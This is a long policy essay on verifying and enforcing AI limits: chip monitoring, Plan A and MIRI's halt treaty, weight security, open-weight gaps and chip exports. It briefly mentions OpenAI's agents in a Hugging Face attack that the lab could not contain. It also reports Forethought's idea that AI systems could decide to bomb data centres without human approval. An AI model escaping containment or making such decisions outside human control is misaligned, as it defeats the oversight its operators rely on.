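A chip could also report on its own work through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions, built into the chip or attached to it, that report or limit its use. Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area and can show an outsider which program ran without revealing the data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that on-chip functions could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But the poor protection that weakens location checks would weaken these functions too, and a government would have to trust a chip designed by its rival's industry. New functions would need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the Oxford report expects it would take several years for enough chips to have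 them.

An attached device would avoid some of this delay. In one proposal, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, saves snapshots of its memory and controls which other chips it may exchange data with. An enclosure destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. However, devices that limit how chips are used would be a serious political problem, because a rival that gained control of them could disable a country's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

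Another option is to limit network speed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, a group produces about 256,000, or roughly one megabyte of plain text, so a connection of about one megabyte a second could carry its output. To train a large model together, the groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, an uncompressed update is two terabytes and would take more than three weeks to send over that connection. A normal training run needs many thousands of updates. A single group of H100s working alone would need about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

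| | Fingerprints and recomputation | Functions in the chip | Limit on network speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it could check | Which models run, how and for what | Which models run and how | Only large training runs |
| Cost | Cankaya's target is below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally below 1% | Possibly new chips | Cheap to install, but the chips become much less useful for training |
| Secrecy | Depends on the guarded room | Depends on the chip's security | Good; inspectors see no code or data |
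| Readiness | Parts exist; no full system | Early versions on sale, but not secure against states | Minor changes to existing technology |

The speed limit looks like the best choice for an early agreement on large training runs. Inspectors would need access to the building to confirm that nobody had rewired the groups, but they wouldn't need to see the company's code. The main weakness is that researchers are learning to train models with much less communication between sites, so the permitted speed would have to fall over time, perhaps until it interfered with ordinary service. Inspectors also couldn't use the limit to tell which model is answering customers. Cankaya thinks such coarse measures would not be enough against secret development or use, and wants evidence that identifies every workload. He is probably right about a register of permitted models, but a treaty that only capped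 training runs could work with less evidence.

### The Oxford report's timetable

*Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) aims for conclusions that hold even if conditions turn out to be unfavorable. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover.

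Despite these assumptions, the report finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, especially agreements to pool resources. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but the report predicts that they will be able to after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Devices attached to the network might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to check, because the weapons move around and their owners want to keep them secret.

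These estimates depend on political will and count from when governments start work. Neither the US nor China seems to have announced a programme to build such a system. The report also leaves major engineering work open, including a roadmap to the neutral data centre and protection for confidential computing against the most sophisticated attackers. For military use, it suggests research on data centres in containers, which a state could move to secret locations after inspection. That might ease the objection to inspecting military sites, although guards and sensors would still have to watch the containers wherever they went.

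Some checks could begin much sooner. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people and need no new hardware: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. It is hard to predict how well these would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The other three layers are technical and use chip functions, network taps and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably still get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

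Even perfect verification would not show that the rules were effective. For example, an inspector might confirm that a model scored below an agreed danger level without knowing whether the test measured the danger. Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still in its early stages.

### Tests and funding

No one has publicly reported testing a complete system on a large AI cluster. The evidence so far consists of designs, simulations and parts that work in other settings. The stock exchange's recording devices, for example, keep up with heavy traffic and produce records that regulators accept. But traders do not control the building that houses the exchange's equipment, whereas a data centre's operator would have years of access to the site and the resources of a government.

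Think tanks, universities and small research groups have done most of the published work. RAND, Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute issued the main overviews. The team behind the fingerprinting design came from several organisations, including the research programme MATS, the non-profit SaferAI and RWTH Aachen University. No government is known to have paid for a full-scale test. Baker and colleagues list research funding as an unsolved problem and name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as possible sources. They also call for pilot projects with companies and for specialists to test the proposed systems by attacking them before any government relies on them.

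Who does the research could matter as much as who pays for it, because Beijing would have reason to suspect a system that only Americans had designed and tested. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. The researchers say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

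A first joint experiment could be small. Cankaya and colleagues think that one AI server, one recording device and one server for rechecking would represent a full data centre fairly well, since a larger system would mostly repeat the same parts. They expect the main difficulty at full scale to be guarding the building and withstanding determined attacks, which a small experiment would only partly test.

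## Agreements to limit or slow AI development

Inspectors who can count chips and check workloads still need an agreed rule to enforce. Governments could ban particular uses or abilities of AI, such as designing pathogens. They could agree to slow development so that models improve no faster than people can test them. Or they could halt the development of stronger models until researchers know how to make them safe.

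| | Forbidden | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use or ability | One activity, or models capable of it | Usually each government at home | Complaints, perhaps sanctions |
| Slower pace | Progress above a ceiling that rises over time | Each side's auditors, in the other's data centres | The other side disables or destroys new data centres |
| Halt | Training above a fixed amount of compute, and research towards stronger models | A coalition's inspectors and intelligence agencies | Pressure such as sanctions on states, possibly prison for researchers |

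These categories overlap. A slowdown, for example, usually has to ban the methods that would make progress fastest.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that states can agree to a ban without a reliable way to enforce it. The treaty, which more than 180 countries have joined, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

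The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The first detailed account of the programme came ten years later from Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain. In the 1990s the convention's members negotiated for six years over a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and might expose companies' secrets.

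The Biological Weapons Convention made biological weapons disreputable, and most of its members probably never wanted them. But it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which did want them and whose scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States and China would be in much the same position under an unverified AI ban. They would also be less likely to learn of a violation by accident, because copying a forbidden model to a hidden server doesn't make people ill, as a pathogen leak can.

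A ban on AI models with a particular ability would require tests as well as inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) discusses a ban on models that could automate AI research. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. But testers cannot yet establish the limits of a model's abilities, because further training may bring out abilities they missed. A country's model could therefore pass every test and still have the banned ability, perhaps without the country knowing.

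### Plan A, a slowdown that two rivals check

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, the most detailed proposal for a slower pace. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

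In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles:

1. Buy time. The parties ban "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster.
2. Publish research. Companies disclose how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely. Companies in several countries may catch up with the leaders, so that no project gains an overwhelming lead.
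4. Keep progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the computing power they have added since it began.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, describes how the deal would work. The two governments would tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. They would then cap how capable models may be, and raise the cap for both countries at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator.

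Kokotajlo's team thinks this is technically feasible because about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. It expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. It also estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be 30,000. In one cluster, that is enough for the 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP calculated earlier. A hidden cluster of this size would be too large for a treaty that banned all runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Plan A can tolerate it because the plan aims to prevent superintelligence, which Plan A estimates would take a hidden project more than a decade to develop.

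The team sees a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3–15%, perhaps for a narrower version of the plan. It also cites the project's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 5–20% range, this implies about a 3–10% chance that a deal begins and lasts ten years without serious impairment. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, but he prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

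### A draft treaty for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes stopping much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a draft agreement that would halt dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

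The draft sets its limits in terms of compute:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the coalition's approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones of the same size. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the upper limit. The limit on chips would support the limits on training reasonably well. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though they could pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Someone with a small legal cluster could therefore easily evade the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban.

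Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to declared ones. The coalition could use economic sanctions to pressure countries that refused to join. Each government would have to make the banned research illegal in its own country and prevent it, and Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt has serious drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. They still prefer a halt because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. This argument depends heavily on the size of the risk, and someone who put it at one in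 10,000 could reasonably reject the treaty because its drawbacks far outweigh its benefits.

Alexander doubts that a halt could last, for three reasons. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as New START did. A country could slowly build dangerous AI on its hidden chips. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's computers were enough to build it. Plan A therefore uses the time it gains to prepare for superintelligence.

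Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the preparation would succeed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, quotes Soares's view that people working with AI on safety would probably reach wrong answers and push ahead anyway. But Soares thinks the attempt might produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to stop. Supporters of a slowdown and supporters of a halt could therefore back many of the same early steps, such as tracking chips, and postpone the choice between the two.

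### How better algorithms erode a limit

How quickly a compute limit becomes outdated depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need

C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. At g = 3, it will need 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
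|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 11.4 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²³ | 2 years |

Governments could respond by lowering the limit. If g = 3, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to hold capability steady. But the 16 chips anyone may keep unmonitored could complete a training run of that size in about 67 days. The coalition would soon have to restrict much smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

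The formula probably exaggerates the danger from small projects. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs, and engineers report that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in larger ones. But AI that automates research could raise g well above its usual value.

MIRI's draft restricts research itself to lower g. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former rate, the 4.2 years in the table would become 42. That slowdown is an optimistic assumption, because the researchers who continued would probably work on the most promising ideas, and some might have government support.

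### Ways to check limits on research

Much of this research would continue despite restrictions on chips. A study of two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind them. MIRI's draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring.

Scher's June 2026 catalogue therefore covers ways to check the research directly. It lists 28 methods, including a few that prevent violations without detecting them.

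| Target | Closest to ready | Intrusive or unready |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8 methods) | Whistleblower channels, interviews, spying | Lie detectors, searches, sting operations |
| Declared laboratories (12) | Signed statements from staff, record-keeping | Monitoring of employees' computers, workplaces without personal devices, AI review of all code |
| Declared chips (5) | Very little | Screening AI conversations for banned research, checking training data |
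| Spread of AI systems and knowledge (3) | Better security at laboratories | Secrecy about algorithms and data |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Pasechnik's defection supports Scher's view, but also shows that an insider may take years to come forward. International inspectors could follow up on a tip. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

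American companies would find the methods for declared laboratories more familiar, although some would be unwelcome. Full-time inspectors could work inside AI laboratories, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report only violations, but inspectors would need to know that the company had shown it all the code and had not tricked it.

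One of the most useful checks is to have inspectors review the code for every large training run in monitored data centres. If a secret project discovered a better algorithm in small experiments on eight chips and then tried to use it in one of these data centres, inspectors could notice the undeclared method. They could not detect it in a secret data centre, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

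Automating AI research would make limits on that research harder to enforce. The number of people who can advance frontier AI is plausibly in the tens of thousands, so inspectors could interview many of them, and a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. Once AI systems could do the research, a state would need only chips and a copy of a capable model to run a secret project. Limits would therefore be much easier to enforce if governments agreed on them before then. As of early December 2026, they haven't begun to negotiate any.

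Plan A's supporters and some who favour a halt also disagree about whether to publish research. Plan A requires openness so that outsiders can notice dangerous methods. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to restrict new knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Publication could give a hidden project useful algorithms. But another commenter replied that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it. Secrecy would therefore do little to reassure either government, though it would keep the algorithm from terrorists and small companies.

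### If the slowdown breaks down

Plan A would stop dangerous improvements in software but let the world's stock of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation, compares these chips to flammable material piling up in a city threatened by fire. The critique uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows n-fold after the deal begins, the speed-up is

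S = 5^(log₁₀ n)

By 2033, compute would have grown about 100-fold, so S would be 25. By 2040, it would have grown about 10,000-fold, and S would be about 600. Changes that might otherwise have taken a year would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040.

To prevent this, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Each side's chips could also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If the United States cheated, China would stop sending the messages and destroy the American sites in Mongolia, and the United States would do the same to the Chinese sites in Canada.

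Forethought doubts that the victim of cheating would retaliate by destroying data centres. If the United States cheated, China could either race with its own data centres intact or start a round of destruction in which it would lose them too. In Plan A's projection for 2040, the United States holds 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If both sides lost what they had built since the deal, only older chips in storage would remain, and the United States would have ten times as much compute as China. Retaliating would therefore weaken China's relative position, so it would do so only if its leaders feared an intelligence explosion more than losing the race.

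The decision would also have to come very quickly. A violation might leave no signal as clear as a missile launch, and a few days of argument among experts could be too long. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could decide to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would solve the problem of hesitation, but it would break the promise Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen to keep major military decisions under human control.

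The critique leans towards a different slowdown, in which governments freeze chip production and let software improve gradually. Less compute would then be available if the deal collapsed. However, software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and systems that became more capable through new software might be harder to understand than larger versions of current models. Forethought's best argument for the freeze is that governments could reverse it by building more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy factories and data centres once much of the economy depended on them.

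### Who would gain from a deal

Friedman accepts that both governments might fear uncontrolled AI but argues that they could still fail to find terms acceptable to both. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which would appeal to Beijing but be unpopular in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would be easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing.

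A simple model shows when both sides could accept a deal. Suppose American leaders think they would win a race with probability p, and Chinese leaders think they would win with probability q. Both believe that the race would end in disaster for everyone with probability c. If a safe deal let them divide the benefits in any proportion, they could find acceptable terms when

(p + q) × (1 − c) < 1

If the Americans put their chance of winning a race at 70% and the Chinese put theirs at 40%, the estimates add up to 110%. Both sides then prefer some deal to a race only if they think the risk of disaster is above about 9%. Inspections would help them trust a deal but would not change their estimates of that risk. Friedman's criticism is therefore strongest if leaders think the risk is small. He also thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled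 themselves.

Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Beijing sees it that way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. As a rising power, China may see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it means that one side or the other could keep losing interest as the race changes.

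The same essay criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the team's scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban the method. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. Few governments would put their data centres at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such a dispute.

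The team replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation. Kokotajlo compares it with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials constantly planned together despite deep distrust and Soviet spying on the American nuclear programme (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose army they could see. A standing panel with deadlines and a temporary ban during disputes would be fairly easy to add to Plan A, although each side would have to accept decisions that went against it.

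Other countries would have to cooperate too. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests in the chip industry, and Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. He also doubts that either superpower's system of government suits the task. A US president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and private owners before reorganising the industry. China can direct its companies more easily but is much less used to independent audits and public disclosure.

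Mowshowitz thinks it is partly a good sign that some critics call the plan too slow and others call it too fast. These opposite objections could also mean that two groups would each block the deal. He agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, since it would impose heavy burdens to prevent a danger they consider remote.

### Monitoring and surveillance

Plan A would let inspectors tap the cables of data centres on which much of the economy would come to depend. The essay on whether Plan A is a deal warns that governments could use this access to read what people ask AI systems. The plan promises privacy for some consumer services but limits the fully private ones to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for services without such protection. Governments could also keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules.

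Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing the proposed rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The rules would cover specialised AI chips, such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, so people would not need a licence for a laptop. The team estimates that a developer would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly.

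The comparison works well for the rules on chips but less well for the rules on how people use them, because a pharmacy's records show who bought a medicine but not what the patient was thinking about. Alexander concedes that Plan A would reduce freedom by banning new open-weight models after 2030, and that a less idealistic government might keep the ban and drop the measures meant to spread power. In response to the essay, a member of the Plan A team said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use.

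The risk to privacy depends largely on what an agreement forbids. Inspectors could enforce a cap on training by limiting network speeds or comparing fingerprints of data, without reading anyone's conversations. Limits on research might require them to screen the questions and answers of every model capable of doing the research. Scher warns that governments could misuse such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. A cap on large training runs is therefore considerably safer for civil liberties than limits on research, though better algorithms would weaken the cap sooner.

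### Calls to slow down, and Washington's refusal

People in the AI industry have also called for restraint, including in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Such calls make it easier for politicians to propose limits, but they are not binding, and a company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to competitors. In November 2026 President Trump rejected global rules for AI.

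His refusal rules out a formal treaty for now but does not change Plan A's timetable. In the team's scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new president chooses a strategy in 2029. Kokotajlo wants governments and companies to use the time until then to develop monitoring equipment, track chips and protect whistleblowers. Another early step would be to require companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development.

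Friedman also favours gradual steps, such as shared tests for specific dangers, limited inspections of civilian data centres, and relief from export controls for countries that comply. These steps would be easier to reverse than Plan A, and cheating by one side would do less damage. They would not stop an intelligence explosion on their own, and Friedman treats a full slowdown as a distant possibility.

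Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slower American research would slow them too. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

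## Securing models and restricting chips

Even without a treaty, a government can slow the spread of dangerous AI on its own. A dangerous ability spreads when someone copies a model that has it or builds another. Copying can take a few hours, while building usually takes months and requires chips, electricity and skilled people.

| Route | Control | Who might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: stealing the weights | Security at the laboratory | Intelligence agencies, insiders |
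| Copying: downloading published weights | Limits on open release | Anyone, once one developer publishes |
| Building: training on a better model's answers | Screening of users | Networks of false accounts |
| Building: buying chips | Export controls | Smugglers, countries with their own chip factories |
| Building: renting chips abroad | Remote-access rules | Front companies |

Screening also has a second purpose, which is to stop people from misusing a model through the developer's own service.

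Chip controls do little against a terrorist group that already has a copy of a model's weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has just enough memory to hold it. The group could rent such a server under a false name. Chip controls matter mainly against states and large companies, which need thousands of chips to train a frontier model or run one for millions of people.

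### Five levels of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | A few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
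| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The best agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Strong passwords and prompt updates stop most amateurs. At level 3 the thief may already work for the company, so no engineer should be able to copy the weights alone. An agency at level 4 can use software flaws nobody else knows about, and at level 5 it might tamper with equipment before the laboratory receives it. RAND concluded that protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

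AI companies can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. A thief could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need almost twelve days at one megabyte a second, which gives the company time to notice. The limit is easier to impose on computers used for research than on those that answer customers, since the answers need bandwidth too.

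Companies say little in public about their defences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had introduced protections against criminal groups and other non-state attackers. These were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state operations, so Anthropic was aiming for roughly level 3 without the protection against insiders. This is the company's own account of its aims, and its security may have improved since. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 raises more doubts about the industry's security. OpenAI's agents did not steal the company's weights, but a laboratory that cannot contain its own software will probably struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. The leading laboratories seem to be around level 3 at best, which would stop most criminals but not China's or Russia's best hackers.

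### Screening users and publishing weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it cannot easily identify the few dangerous users. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about a million innocent people. The company could not investigate them all. It can more realistically block particular kinds of requests for everyone, and let hospitals, security firms and biologists apply for fuller access.

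Screening may also slow rivals who train their models on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at attacking software, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if the American models refuse to give answers that could teach another model to hack, but the test results alone cannot confirm this explanation.

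Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can screen its users. Kimi K3 helped the testers with attacks without objecting. Even if a published model refuses, users can remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The same report gives the main argument for publishing, which is that people can adapt open models to their needs and collaborate more easily. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models also help researchers examine AI's safety and security (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He is correct, though Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models.

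Delaying the release of open models would keep most of the benefits that a ban would give up. A developer could test a model for dangerous abilities, let defenders use it first and publish the weights some months later. But the open-weight models that AISI compared with the frontier are Chinese, so an American rule on release would do little unless Beijing adopted a similar one. Beijing has some reason to do so, because criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals. Treasury Secretary Bessent also said the aim of the AI talks in May was to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

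### How much time restriction buys

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on a general index of ability, according to Epoch AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

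The true gap may be larger than Epoch AI's figure of four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months. The paper also notes that some companies that host open models run them badly, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

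The closed models' abilities at release matter most for criminal use. AISI tests models on 95 narrow hacking tasks and in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an attacker has to break into step by step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these multi-step attacks from beginning to end (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). AISI saw the result as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one developer, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already done much better than earlier models.

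If the gap stays at four to seven months, a criminal gang that OpenAI would never accept as a customer could soon download a similar model. The gang would not need a skilled hacker for every step, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models are much cheaper to run. This may overstate the threat, because a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one with alert staff, and Kimi K3's results suggest that the ability to carry out the hardest attacks may take longer to spread than the average gap implies.

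Defenders can use the delay if they get access to the closed model first. They have enough time when

L > f + r + i

Here L is the delay before attackers get a similar model, f the time to find the flaws it could exploit, r the time to repair them, and i the time for users to install the repairs. Suppose engineers need 30 days to find the flaws in hospital software and 30 to repair them, and hospitals take another 90 to install the repairs. The total is 150 days, which is less than seven months but more than four. Faster installation would help most in this example. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for software flaws, could shorten the repair stage but cannot make hospitals install the repairs.

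Keeping a model closed for a few months helps less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. Firms that make DNA to order could improve their checks on customers in that time, but even the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval in late 2020. It would therefore be reasonable to keep a model that could help design a pathogen closed for much longer than one that can only find flaws in software.

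### The H200 licences

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, US laboratories had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States. None of the listed conditions required buyers to test their AI models or report accidents.

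Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but few chips arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting some of the sales. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (Republic World, citing Reuters) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

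If the first figure is right, the chips waiting in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's median estimate put at 660,000 H100-equivalents. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of sales to China that Nvidia reported for the whole H200 product family in the quarter to 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion. The figure may include chips that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold, or it may be too high.

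Chinese demand for the H200 was thus weak mainly because Beijing held it down. Chinese companies needed more computing power, but their government wanted them to buy domestic chips. Some American officials were more eager for the sales than Beijing was. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

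Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied for him. It is unclear whether shipments have resumed.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after American controls tightened, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, IFP had forecast that rented overseas capacity would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. Epoch AI estimated smuggling's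 share at about a third in 2025, so IFP either expected other supplies to grow quickly or counted differently.

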